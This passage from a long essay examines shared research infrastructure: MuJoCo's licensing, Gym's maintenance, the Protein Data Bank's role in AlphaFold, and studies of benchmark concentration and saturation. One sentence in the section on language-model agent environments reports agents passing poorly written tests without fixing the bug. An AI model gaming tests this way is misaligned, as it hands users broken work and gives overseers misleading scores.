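MuJoCo's price depended on the licence. Researchers at Cardiff University, quoted by the technology site TechTalks, said an institutional licence cost at least $3,000 a year and was often unaffordable. A post on OzBargain, an Australian bargain-hunting forum and so a weak source, lists $500 for non-commercial use and $2,000 for commercial use. These prices are far below the $26,400 that a typical Landsat study cost before 1995, but they could still prevent a student from using MuJoCo.

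OpenAI released Roboschool, a free set of similar tasks, in 2017 after many Gym users complained about MuJoCo's licence. *S-RL Toolbox* (2018) lists a "non-free physics engine" among the drawbacks of existing robot tasks. Many researchers turned to PyBullet, a free simulator. Free substitutes let them do research, but scores from a different physics simulator could not be compared directly with published MuJoCo scores, so the licence limited who could make that comparison as well as who could use the software.

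DeepMind (2021) announced on 18 October that it had bought MuJoCo and made it free to use, and DeepMind (2022) opened the source code the following May. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open software, counted 2,830 changes by 87 people, including 1,129 changes in the latest year it covered. Some of the contributors were surely DeepMind staff, so the count doesn't show how much outsiders improved the software.

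Published accounts of the change record prices and complaints, but not how many people entered the field because of it. The design of the Landsat study would suit this question. Researchers could compare papers on MuJoCo tasks before and after October 2021 with papers on Atari games, which were free throughout, and look for authors and institutions new to robot simulation. The free substitutes would probably make the effect smaller, and it would be hard to separate from the effect of the falling cost of GPU-based simulators in the same years.

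### How Gym lost its maintainers

According to the Farama Foundation, OpenAI put few resources into Gym after releasing it, and nobody was maintaining it by late 2020. In early 2021 OpenAI handed control to the volunteers behind PettingZoo, who found that in many cases Gym could not even be installed. A large part of the field depended on the library, which makes this a clear case of underprovision. In October 2022 the volunteers launched Gymnasium, which continues Gym's code under the foundation's control. According to Gym's documentation, Gym will receive no more updates or fixes. For a program already using the latest version of Gym, switching required changing one line of code.

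The new maintainers also fixed a fault in Gym's interface, whose single `done` flag did not clearly distinguish failure from running out of time. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium* that an agent learns by estimating the reward still to come, which is zero after a failure but not after an arbitrary time limit. Suppose an agent earns one point a step for balancing a pole and counts each future point as worth 1% less for every step it has to wait. An agent that could balance indefinitely should value its position at 100 points. If it mistakes the time limit for a fall, it learns a value of zero for that position, even though it was balancing successfully. Gymnasium reports the two endings separately, so one repair can benefit every algorithm, but users had to change their code to get it.

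A shared environment can also split into different versions when it is neglected. Towers, Terry and Kwiatkowski (2024), in *Gymnasium v1.0*, describe how OpenAI's Atari code became a copy of a copy of the original, so repairs to the original did not reach Gym users. DeepMind had meanwhile made its own modifications and published only some of them. The groups eventually agreed to merge their changes into the original. Older versions of the MuJoCo tasks have a similar problem. They rely on a connecting library that nobody maintains, so Gymnasium's maintainers moved them to a separate project to support newer versions of Python (Ecosyste.ms, *Recent Releases of gymnasium*).

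Volunteers had done all of the Farama Foundation's work by 2022, and the foundation was asking for donations to employ its main developers. It now lists 12 core members, more than 800 contributors and over 400 million installations across its libraries. It still seeks money for full-time engineers, as do the maintainers of much other research software.

### Environments for language-model agents

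The newest environments train agents built on language models to write code, browse websites or use office software. A typical one gives the model a copy of a software project with a known fault, lets it run commands, and rewards it if the project's tests pass at the end. SWE-Gym, which academic researchers published in December 2024, has 2,438 such tasks from real Python projects. OpenEnv, which Meta and the model-sharing company Hugging Face released in October 2025, uses `reset` and `step` functions modelled on Gymnasium's. This extends the 2016 interface to tasks its designers did not have in mind.

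Environments for language-model agents have some of the same weaknesses as earlier ones. An agent can pass a poorly written test without fixing the bug, much as the Brute scored well without learning to play. Changing the test or the time limit changes the score, so two laboratories can again report results that share a task name but aren't comparable. Each attempt also requires running a language model for many steps, which makes repeated runs expensive. AI companies keep many of their own training environments private, so outside researchers can't build on them.

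## The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

Journals require structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, to share their data before publication. This rule has helped the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive, grow to more than 227,000 structures. DeepMind used the archive to train AlphaFold 2, a program that in 2020 predicted most of the shapes in a blind test about as accurately as experiments had measured them. DeepMind also published its training method, so the link between the shared data and the result is unusually easy to trace.

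### The protein structure problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does and where a drug could attach to it. The order of the amino acids is cheap to find because DNA encodes it, and public databases hold hundreds of millions of these sequences.

Finding a protein's shape usually takes an experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, a laboratory grows the protein into a crystal, fires X-rays at it and works out the structure from the pattern of scattered rays. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, put the cost of one structure at $100,000 to $300,000 and the time at months to years. Many attempts fail. Even an American programme designed to solve structures in bulk got fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins into the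 archive. Fewer than 0.1% of known proteins have a structure determined by experiment.

A computer cannot find a protein's structure by trying every possible shape. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal calculated that a chain of 100 amino acids could take about 10⁴⁷ shapes. Checking them all at 10¹³ shapes a second would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A program that predicts structures therefore needs some way to narrow the search, and known structures are one source of clues.

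### How the archive grew

In the 1960s, scientists shared protein structures by mailing boxes of punched cards or magnetic tape. At a symposium in June 1971, the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered to host a common archive at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. According to *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource*, he flew to Cambridge immediately afterwards to recruit Olga Kennard, who ran a similar archive for small molecules. The PDB opened that October with seven structures.

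*The data universe of structural biology* recounts that deposits were voluntary at first. Hill and Stein (2026) write in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that since the 1990s researchers have had to deposit a structure to publish a paper about it. Funding agencies generally require deposits too, according to the legal review site Jotwell. The publication rule largely solves underprovision, because a scientist who has spent $100,000 on a structure gains little by giving it to rivals but must do so to publish. The archive keeps each deposit confidential until publication, or for a year at most.

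Each deposited structure can also make later ones easier to solve. X-ray scattering data lack part of the information needed to reconstruct a protein's shape, and researchers can fill the gap by starting from a similar structure that has already been solved. This method, called molecular replacement, generally works when the two proteins share at least 30% of their amino acids. Hill and Stein find that almost 90% of the X-ray structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 used it, and those structures can in turn help researchers solve others.

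According to *The role of structural bioinformatics resources*, the Protein Data Bank's growth was essentially exponential for many years but had become roughly linear by about 2012, when the archive held 80,000 structures. By then researchers had solved many of the easier proteins and were moving on to harder ones. *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models* counts more than 227,000 structures in 2024, so the archive added roughly 12,000 a year after 2012, compared with 9,250 in 2011. Harder problems seem to have offset much of the help from earlier structures, as Jones's growth theory allows. The count gives a small protein the same weight as a huge molecular machine, so it understates how much the later work achieved.

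Repeating the experiments would cost far more than storing their results. At $100,000 each, redetermining 227,000 structures would cost about $23 billion. Many are near-duplicates, but even the 130,000 or so unique protein structures would cost $13 billion. By comparison, the American data centre, which runs the archive with partners in Europe and Asia, received about $7 million a year under the five-year grant that began in 2019.

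*RCSB Protein Data Bank*, an account by the American centre, also reports an estimate that its website is worth $5.5 billion a year. Analysts at Rutgers University, where the centre is based, multiplied the time people spent using the site and its data by typical wages. This measures the value of users' time rather than the benefit they get from the site, so a slower website that took up more of their time would appear more valuable.

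### Racing to deposit

The deposit rule ensures that scientists share their structures, but it doesn't stop them from rushing the work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models a scientist who is deciding how long to keep improving a structure when a rival might publish first. The model predicts that scientists will rush the most important proteins most, because those attract the most rivals.

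Researchers can use the archive to test this prediction because it records standard measures of quality, such as how finely an experiment resolved the protein and how well the model fits the data. Scientists also report when they collected their data. These dates show who was working on the same protein at the same time, as the economist Matt Clancy explains in his newsletter.

As the model predicted, proteins with more scientific potential drew more competition, and scientists finished their structures faster and to a lower standard. The race itself probably explains much of this pattern, since it was weaker among scientists whose jobs put less emphasis on publishing first, though important proteins might also be harder to solve well. Hill and Stein estimate that bringing the low-quality structures produced since 1971 up to standard would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. *Scooped!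 Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found a moderate penalty for losing a race, with losing teams receiving 21% fewer citations and being less likely to publish in top journals.

Later users can correct some of the errors in deposited structures. Since February 2008 the archive has required scientists to deposit the X-ray measurements behind each crystal structure. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* points out that this allows others, in principle, to check a model and improve it.

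### CASP and the prediction scores

In 1994 computational biologists launched a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction. Every two years, the organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet released. The teams predict the structures, and the organisers compare the predictions with the experimental results. Each round uses new proteins to keep teams from tuning their programs to one fixed test set, which was a worry with ImageNet.

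The main score, GDT_TS, measures how many amino acids a program places close to their true positions. The organisers lay the predicted shape over the experimental one and count the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their experimental positions. The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances scores 70. Assessors long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result.

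Hill and Stein report that the winning team's average score rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The proteins differ in difficulty from round to round, so these averages are only roughly comparable. Still, the archive grew from fewer than 9,250 structures in 1996 to 80,000 in 2012 without a breakthrough in prediction.

The first AlphaFold raised the average to nearly 60 in 2018. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* reports that DeepMind trained it on 29,427 structures, filtered to remove close relatives. AlphaFold 2, a completely different model, reached nearly 90 in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the backbone's position, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

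### How AlphaFold 2 used shared data

AlphaFold 2 learned from PDB structures released up to 30 April 2018. Mohnen and Gans say there were about 170,000, but the number must have been lower, because *Analysis of impact metrics for the Protein Data Bank* reports just over 140,000 structures in the whole archive later that year. Popular proteins appear in the archive many times, so Jumper and colleagues grouped similar chains and sampled each member of a large group less often. They trained the network on stretches of 256 amino acids at a time, adjusting it to bring its predicted atom positions closer to the deposited ones.

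The network also needs the sequences of related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one may damage the protein unless the other also changes. Positions that change together across many species are therefore probably close in the folded shape. One of the sequence databases, BFD, groups about 2.2 billion sequences into 66 million families. Jumper and colleagues released it publicly, and several CASP teams used it.

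To measure how much the program depended on these databases, they ran the 2020 contest proteins again with some of the sequences missing.

| Database removed | Fall in average GDT score |
|---|---|
| BFD | 0.4 |
| MGnify, largely sequences from environmental samples | 0.7 |
| Both | 6.1 |

Either database could largely replace the other, but AlphaFold needed at least one of them for some proteins. Removing databases barely changed most scores but moved a few by more than 20 points. Accuracy dropped substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences and improved little beyond about 100. Adding sequences therefore helps most for protein families with few known sequences, with diminishing returns after that.

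The next step, self-distillation, let the network learn from proteins whose structures had not been solved. Jumper and colleagues used a network trained on the PDB to predict structures for 355,993 sequences, and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. They made the new network's task harder, for instance by cropping proteins and hiding some of the related sequences, so that it could not easily reproduce the first network's predictions. Self-distillation improved accuracy considerably, although a network trained only on PDB structures was already highly accurate.

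When it makes a prediction, AlphaFold 2 can also look up solved structures of similar proteins as templates. Hill and Stein note that it does nearly as well without them. But it still depends on the archive, because its parameters store what it learned from the archive in training.

AlphaFold searched the sequence databases with free tools, including HMMER, and its developers built the network with the open library TensorFlow. The Protein Data Bank also supplied 10,795 newer protein chains for testing the finished system outside the CASP contest.

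### Whether the deposits were a precondition

Without experimental structures, the first network would have had no correct answers to learn from, and self-distillation could not have started. *From integrative structural biology to cell biology* calls structural bioinformatics inconceivable without the PDB. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* credits the archive's growth with making ambitious machine learning methods possible.

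The field may not have needed all five decades of deposits. Gustaf Ahdritz, Mohammed AlQuraishi and their colleagues built OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2 that they could train from scratch. They found that it reached most of its full accuracy when trained on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual training set. The archive reached that size in the late 1990s. However, a random sample of the modern archive is more varied than the whole archive was then, and the designers of AlphaFold 2 could use the full collection when choosing between designs.

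The Protein Data Bank alone was certainly not enough to produce AlphaFold's accuracy. Every CASP team could download it, and several also had BFD, yet the runner-up's median error was almost three times AlphaFold's. Much of the difference must have come from the network's design, the team's skill and the computing power. The final training took about eleven days on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores, which is modest, but this excludes the computing used on designs that DeepMind tried and rejected.

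Other fields may find this success hard to copy. A protein's shape is a physical fact, so a good structure from 1985 is still correct today, whereas reviewers of ImageNet often disagreed about the right label. Proteins do move, though, and AlphaFold 2 usually predicts only one of the shapes a protein can take. Biologists also agreed on what to predict and how to score it, and they worked on the same question for more than fifty years, but there is no comparable score for explanations of how a protein causes a disease.

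The Protein Data Bank's institutions were also unusual. Machine learning has no general rule requiring researchers to deposit their data in one place, and few of its datasets have had public funding for a decade, let alone five. Copying only the contest would leave out most of what made the archive useful.

### What researchers did with the predictions

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and, with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost every human protein. A year later the database held more than 200 million. The Protein Data Bank, which experimenters had built over fifty years, had led to another shared resource that was hundreds of times larger but held predictions instead of measurements.

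Hill and Stein used the release as a natural experiment. It added little information about proteins that already had an experimental structure, but it provided predicted structures for unsolved proteins. They compared research on the two groups from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that reported structures. Research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, and by 35% to 40% in 2024 alone. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, but as in the Landsat study, some of the relative rise may come from researchers switching topics.

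They found no similar shift in early drug research, measured by tests of whether small molecules act on a protein, though the estimates are noisy. Knowing a protein's shape may not be enough to start work on a drug when its role in disease is still unknown.

Laboratories kept depositing structures in the Protein Data Bank at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release, and many used its predictions as starting points for molecular replacement. Among newly deposited X-ray structures with no similar solved protein, the share that used molecular replacement rose from just under 50% to about 70%. AlphaFold, which was trained partly on the archive, thus made new structures easier to add.

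Mohnen and Gans found a possible weakness in this loop. They measured how much of each protein AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence, then compared deposits for well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins before and after its release. The table shows the estimated change in deposits for a protein predicted entirely with high confidence.

| Kind of deposit | Change |
|---|---|
| All deposits | +41% |
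| Further structures of proteins already solved | +64% |
| New shapes of a protein | +41% |
| First structure in a family of similar sequences | −49% |
| Structures with a new kind of fold | −62% |

First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. The 41% rise in total deposits comes from comparing well-predicted proteins with others, so it can be consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total. Experimenters could have moved towards well-predicted proteins without doing more work overall. Few proteins lack confident predictions entirely, so the estimates for complete coverage also depend on extrapolation.

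If these results are right, the next generation of models will have more data about familiar proteins and less about unfamiliar ones. Mohnen and Gans do not claim that this is worse. Newer models try to predict alternative shapes and how proteins bind to drugs, and the additional experiments provide much of the data they need. But a laboratory gets little of the benefit when its unusual structure improves someone else's model, so laboratories may produce too few unusual structures even when a rule requires everyone to share.

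There is less evidence about entry. Deposits of further structures rose more among laboratories that had already worked on a protein (138%) than among those new to it (58%). Yu, in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, found that structural biologists published no more papers than before, relative to other life scientists, though citations to their new projects rose by 10%. Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaFold's developer, describes two Turkish undergraduates who taught themselves structural biology during the pandemic. None of these sources gives the number of people who entered the field.

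### AlphaFold 3 and the archive's funding

In May 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules. Outsiders could use it only through a restricted server for non-commercial work, and many scientists protested that they could not check or extend it without its code. That November the company published the code for non-commercial use and began giving academics the weights on request. In the same month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a comparable model that anyone could use, including companies. They could train it because the experimental structures were still public.

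The American data centre, RCSB PDB, has reasonably secure funding. The National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy renewed the centre's joint grant in early 2024 for five years. In September 2026, its *Software Developers* (2026) page advertised jobs for a database specialist and an infrastructure lead. Congress kept the NIH budget at $47.2 billion for 2026, but The Scientist's *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026) describes new awards becoming fewer and slower.

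Some of the other resources behind AlphaFold 2 have less secure funding. Sean Eddy's laboratory at Harvard, which developed HMMER, lost its NIH funding in 2025. Texas Public Radio's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) reports that he has had to let go almost all of his staff of more than a dozen. In Europe, the European Commission has set aside €65 million for open biological databases, including €30 million for UniProt, one of the sources of AlphaFold 2's sequences. According to The Brussels Times' *EU invests €65m to bolster key biotech data amid funding vulnerabilities*, some of these databases rely on fragmented, short-term grants that put their upkeep at risk.

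## Studies of how machine learning papers use benchmarks

The histories of ImageNet and the Protein Data Bank cover resources that succeeded. Publication records also include datasets that hardly anyone adopted, so they better show what usually happens after a group publishes a benchmark. Sociologists have combined these records with interviews to explain how benchmarks came to organise machine learning research.

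### DARPA's speech contests

For *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including officials who had introduced early contests, and analysed 90,000 papers published in 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. They trace benchmarking to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had paid for much of the early work on AI.

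For decades DARPA gave a few elite laboratories large grants with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered programs that reason from hand-written rules, recalled meetings at which 20 or 30 leading researchers helped the agency plan its next projects. Anyone who had studied under one of them was an insider. Officials often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and according to a history that DARPA commissioned, they looked for signs of nervousness when grantees presented to one another. By the late 1980s the promised systems had not appeared, and the funding stopped.

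In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, wanted to know what the money was achieving. He proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The team that got the most words right would win the grant, and every team had to share its methods. DARPA called this the Common Task Framework.

Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system that used rules, and BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. The statistical model won narrowly. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical approach won easily.

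John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry, recalled that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Two contests did more to settle the argument than years of debate, even though counting correct words was a crude way to score a transcript, since it treated a missed name like a missed "the". Timing also helped, because hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s but researchers didn't have enough computing power and digital speech to train them well until the 1980s.

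### What newcomers and funders gained

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks let the field absorb newcomers quickly because a score could replace other credentials. Researchers no longer had to join one of the rival schools of thought about intelligence. Anyone whose method beat the previous best score deserved a hearing, and company engineers competed alongside academics. Newcomers also avoided a fixed cost because well-funded institutions pay to collect and label the data, as Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*.

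Benchmark scores appealed to funders, who could read them without understanding the method. Small annual gains indicated steady progress, and a large jump indicated a major innovation. Peer review and citations could take years to show the same thing. The use of benchmarks spread from speech to translation, information retrieval and computer vision, and companies later began to sponsor their own contests.

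This part of the argument relies mainly on participants' memories, and people who ran the contests have reasons to judge them favorably. Koch and Peterson do not count how many researchers entered the field because of benchmarks. The growth from two teams to seven is weak evidence of open entry, because DARPA chose whom to invite.

### The monoculture argument

Koch and Peterson think that the same practice eventually narrowed the field, though not at first. Through the 1990s and 2000s, decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular for a time. Reviewers cared about more than scores. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, also asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation, and many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that could learn from little data. Data and computing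 power were also scarce, so no method could build a large lead.

That changed after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. More data and more GPUs could raise the scores of neural networks further than those of other methods. Koch and Peterson count a multiplying number of deep learning papers from 2013 and a flat number on other approaches, whose share of the growing field therefore shrank.

Koch and Peterson explain the shift partly by career incentives. If a paper needs the best score to be published in a leading venue, the safest plan is to take the current best system and change it slightly. Companies had a similar reason to stay with larger models. A scientist at Apple told them that the gains from adding data and computation might diminish, "but at least you are guaranteed". Google and Facebook had the data and machines to scale up in this way, so they gained influence over the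 research agenda at the expense of universities and government. Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows one crop. The monoculture produces a great deal, but they think the field gave up explanation, mathematical theory and data efficiency in return.

The contests ran for 25 years without producing a monoculture, so they cannot be its only cause, and Koch and Peterson credit GPUs, large datasets and corporate money as well. Their counts also fit a simpler explanation, that researchers left the older methods because the new one worked better. A flat line in those counts could mean that an idea was neglected or that people had good reason to drop it. Koch and Peterson say that nobody can determine whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge than freer research.

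A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a feedback loop between benchmarks and large neural networks. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which favored large neural networks. Because these networks are hard to understand, reviewers found it harder to judge them in any other way, and the field came to depend more on benchmarks.

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, said in an interview that the field had been seeing diminishing returns for years, because training runs that cost a hundred times as much produced models that were perhaps twice as good. He did not say what scale he was using, and his estimate concerns spending on computation, whereas this section concerns returns to research effort.

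### Which datasets researchers choose

To measure concentration directly, Koch, Denton and their co-authors downloaded Papers With Code in June 2021. This public catalogue linked machine learning papers to the tasks they tackled and the datasets they used. They followed 133 tasks, such as image generation, from 2015 to 2020. Their separate analysis of who makes the datasets covered 43,140 dataset uses in 26,535 papers, counting a paper that tests a method on three datasets as three uses.

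Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe unequal incomes. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. The coefficient is the average difference in use between pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average use. Suppose a task has four datasets with 12, 5, 2 and 1 uses. The six differences are 7, 10, 11, 3, 4 and 1, which average 6. The average use is 5, so the coefficient is 6/10, or 0.60. The formula is Σ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*(*n* − 1)*x̄*), where *x*ᵢ is the number of uses of dataset *i*, *n* is the number of datasets, *x̄* is the average use, and the sum counts each pair in both orders.

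| Uses of four datasets | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 3, 1 | 0.50 |
| 12, 5, 2, 1 | 0.60 |
| 20, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.113 over the five years, slightly more than the difference between the second and third rows of the table. The rise was weaker in natural language processing, the study of programs that handle text.

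Koch and colleagues interpret this as concentration on fewer and fewer datasets, but the coefficient can also rise when people publish new datasets that attract little use. Adding two datasets with one use each to the second row raises the coefficient from 0.50 to 0.56, although nobody has stopped using the other four and the leader's share has fallen. This matters here because Koch and colleagues also found that researchers were creating plenty of datasets.

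| Kind of task | Median share of papers using a dataset borrowed from another task | Median share of datasets created for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Natural language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

For the typical task, most of the datasets were developed for that task, but most of the papers use datasets borrowed from other tasks. Borrowing spreads the cost of a dataset over more papers, which is efficient under the fixed-cost model, but it can also leave a field testing the wrong thing. Only 7.49% of the image generation papers used a dataset developed for image generation.

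Use is even more concentrated among the institutions that make datasets than among the datasets themselves. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of all uses. One of the researchers told AIhub, a site that covers AI research, that they had looked at about 400 institutions, so these twelve were about 3% of the total. The Gini coefficient across institutions passed 0.80. Koch and colleagues suspect that this concentration lets a few companies, governments and universities steer the field. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets had been funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. The institutions that made those four may have been the only ones able to afford the work, and the study does not test whether their interests changed what others researched.

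Volunteers supplied much of the catalogue, which covered recent papers better than old ones. Koch and colleagues found the same main trends when they repeated the analysis with different rules for cleaning the data. But their data end before chatbots became popular, so the figures describe a field that mostly trained a separate model for each task.

### How many benchmarks anybody uses

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used the same catalogue to follow 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language. Only 51% had results from three or more dates, so about half had almost no record of one group improving on another's result. Among language datasets that first appeared in 2018, the most popular 22% were used in as many papers as the other 78%.

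They then sorted the best-score records by shape, keeping those with at least five entries over at least a year. That left 1,079 records from 654 benchmarks.

| Shape of the record | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

A benchmark's record score may stay flat because scores have reached their limit, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. The 241 late rises show that a benchmark with no recent improvement isn't necessarily finished.

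Ott and colleagues also summarise a 2021 study by Martínez-Plumed and others of who set the records on 25 popular benchmarks. Long-standing collaborations between American or Asian universities and large technology companies dominated, even though open data let anyone compete.

### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, updated this work for language models. They chose 60 text benchmarks, most of which major developers had repeatedly reported or other papers had widely cited, and tested whether the top five models' scores were still far enough apart to distinguish the models. Their index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the chance variation expected in that gap. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with chance variation.

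If a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is about 0.82, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth-best scores 80%, the index is about 0.02, which is low. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those over five, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks had evidently stopped distinguishing between the leading models within two years.

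The exact count depends on a debatable choice. To keep the few very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, which in the example is 100 instead of 10,000. With all 10,000, a two-point gap would be well outside the noise and the index would fall almost to zero. When they used the actual numbers of questions, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same class. The order of the benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the figure of 29. The index also flags tests on which the leading models are stuck together at a low score, which they call stagnation and which differs from saturation in the usual sense.

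They looked for features that keep a benchmark useful. Hiding the test questions made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions. Larger tests saturated less, but this is partly a result of the formula, in which more questions mean less noise. They found that tests written by experts seemed to last longer, and named ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as one that had remained unsaturated. The ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, has since verified a score of 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

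### What a short life does to the cost of building

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best score was about 5% on 50 problems when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, describes an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores do not come from quite the same test.

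SWE-bench Verified measures how well models repair real software. OpenAI dropped it in February 2026, about eighteen months after its release in August 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that the company checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected correct repairs. Models had also seen some of the problems in training.

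Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news when a test is sound, because it shows that models can now do the task. FrontierMath is probably an example. But SWE-bench Verified stopped being a good measure partly because of flaws in the test itself, so its final scores are harder to interpret.

The less time a benchmark stays in use, the fewer papers benefit from the work of building it. Suppose a benchmark takes 60 person-months to build, five papers a month use it, and each paper saves one person-month by not having to make its own test. The benchmark would have to stay in use for 12 months to save as much work as it took to build.

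| Useful life | Papers | Building cost per paper | Net saving to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 300 | 0.2 | 240 |
| 14 months | 70 | 0.86 | 10 |
| 10 months | 50 | 1.2 | −10 |

These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any benchmark. At fourteen months, correcting faulty questions could use up the whole saving. Harder tests probably also cost more to write, because fewer people can write problems that the best models can't solve. A larger field can make up for a test's shorter life if more papers use it each month. In this example, about 21 papers a month would bring the cost per paper back to 0.2. Researchers who study small models can also keep using a test after the leading models have mastered it. Nobody has published the building costs and monthly use of enough benchmarks to show which effect is larger.

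### Whether comparability is worth the narrowing

Critics argue that a field can become locked into its benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes how developers often introduce a test together with a new model, and the test becomes a standard because the model is popular. The test is then hard to replace with a newer one, even if the newer one is better.

*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of increasing returns to benchmark-driven research. The paper argues that laboratories with computing power, engineers and experience of the standard tests find each new result easier to produce, while somebody with an unfamiliar idea has to recreate years of tuning to get comparable results. Its main example is machine translation, where researchers had tried neural networks by 1997 but statistical methods dominated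 until there was enough data and computing power in the 2010s. Such returns would benefit the laboratories that have them but leave the field as a whole worse off.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that reviewers tend to expect large experiments, so a small group with a good idea may be unable to publish it. If so, leaderboards make it harder for research to get noticed, even though free benchmarks make it easier to start.

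Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe the discoveries a field failed to make. They compare their case with conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove useful. Their own examples are mixed evidence. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other to produce realistic images, did not claim that its method was better than existing ones. The conference accepted it even though a reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. Neural translation eventually outperformed its rivals on the same kind of benchmark where they had previously done better.

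*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks, including that they serve industry's objectives and give large technology companies an advantage, but still credits them with the field's progress. Shared benchmarks also let researchers compare methods, a benefit that is easy to forget once a field has it. Before 1987, speech researchers could not agree on whether rules or statistics worked better, and a common test settled the question within two years. Using many tests is not clearly better, because researchers may then report only those on which their method does best, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note.

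A common test seems worth its drawbacks for deciding which of two methods does a defined task better. In the ImageNot experiment, well-known designs kept their ranking on a very different set of pictures, which suggests that the choice of test matters less to such comparisons than critics fear. The case for concentrating on a few common tests is weaker where a score leaves out something people want, such as an explanation of why a method works or the ability to learn from few examples. Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences rank papers separately for novelty and for performance, and accept the best of each. That would keep the common tests without making a high score the only route to publication.

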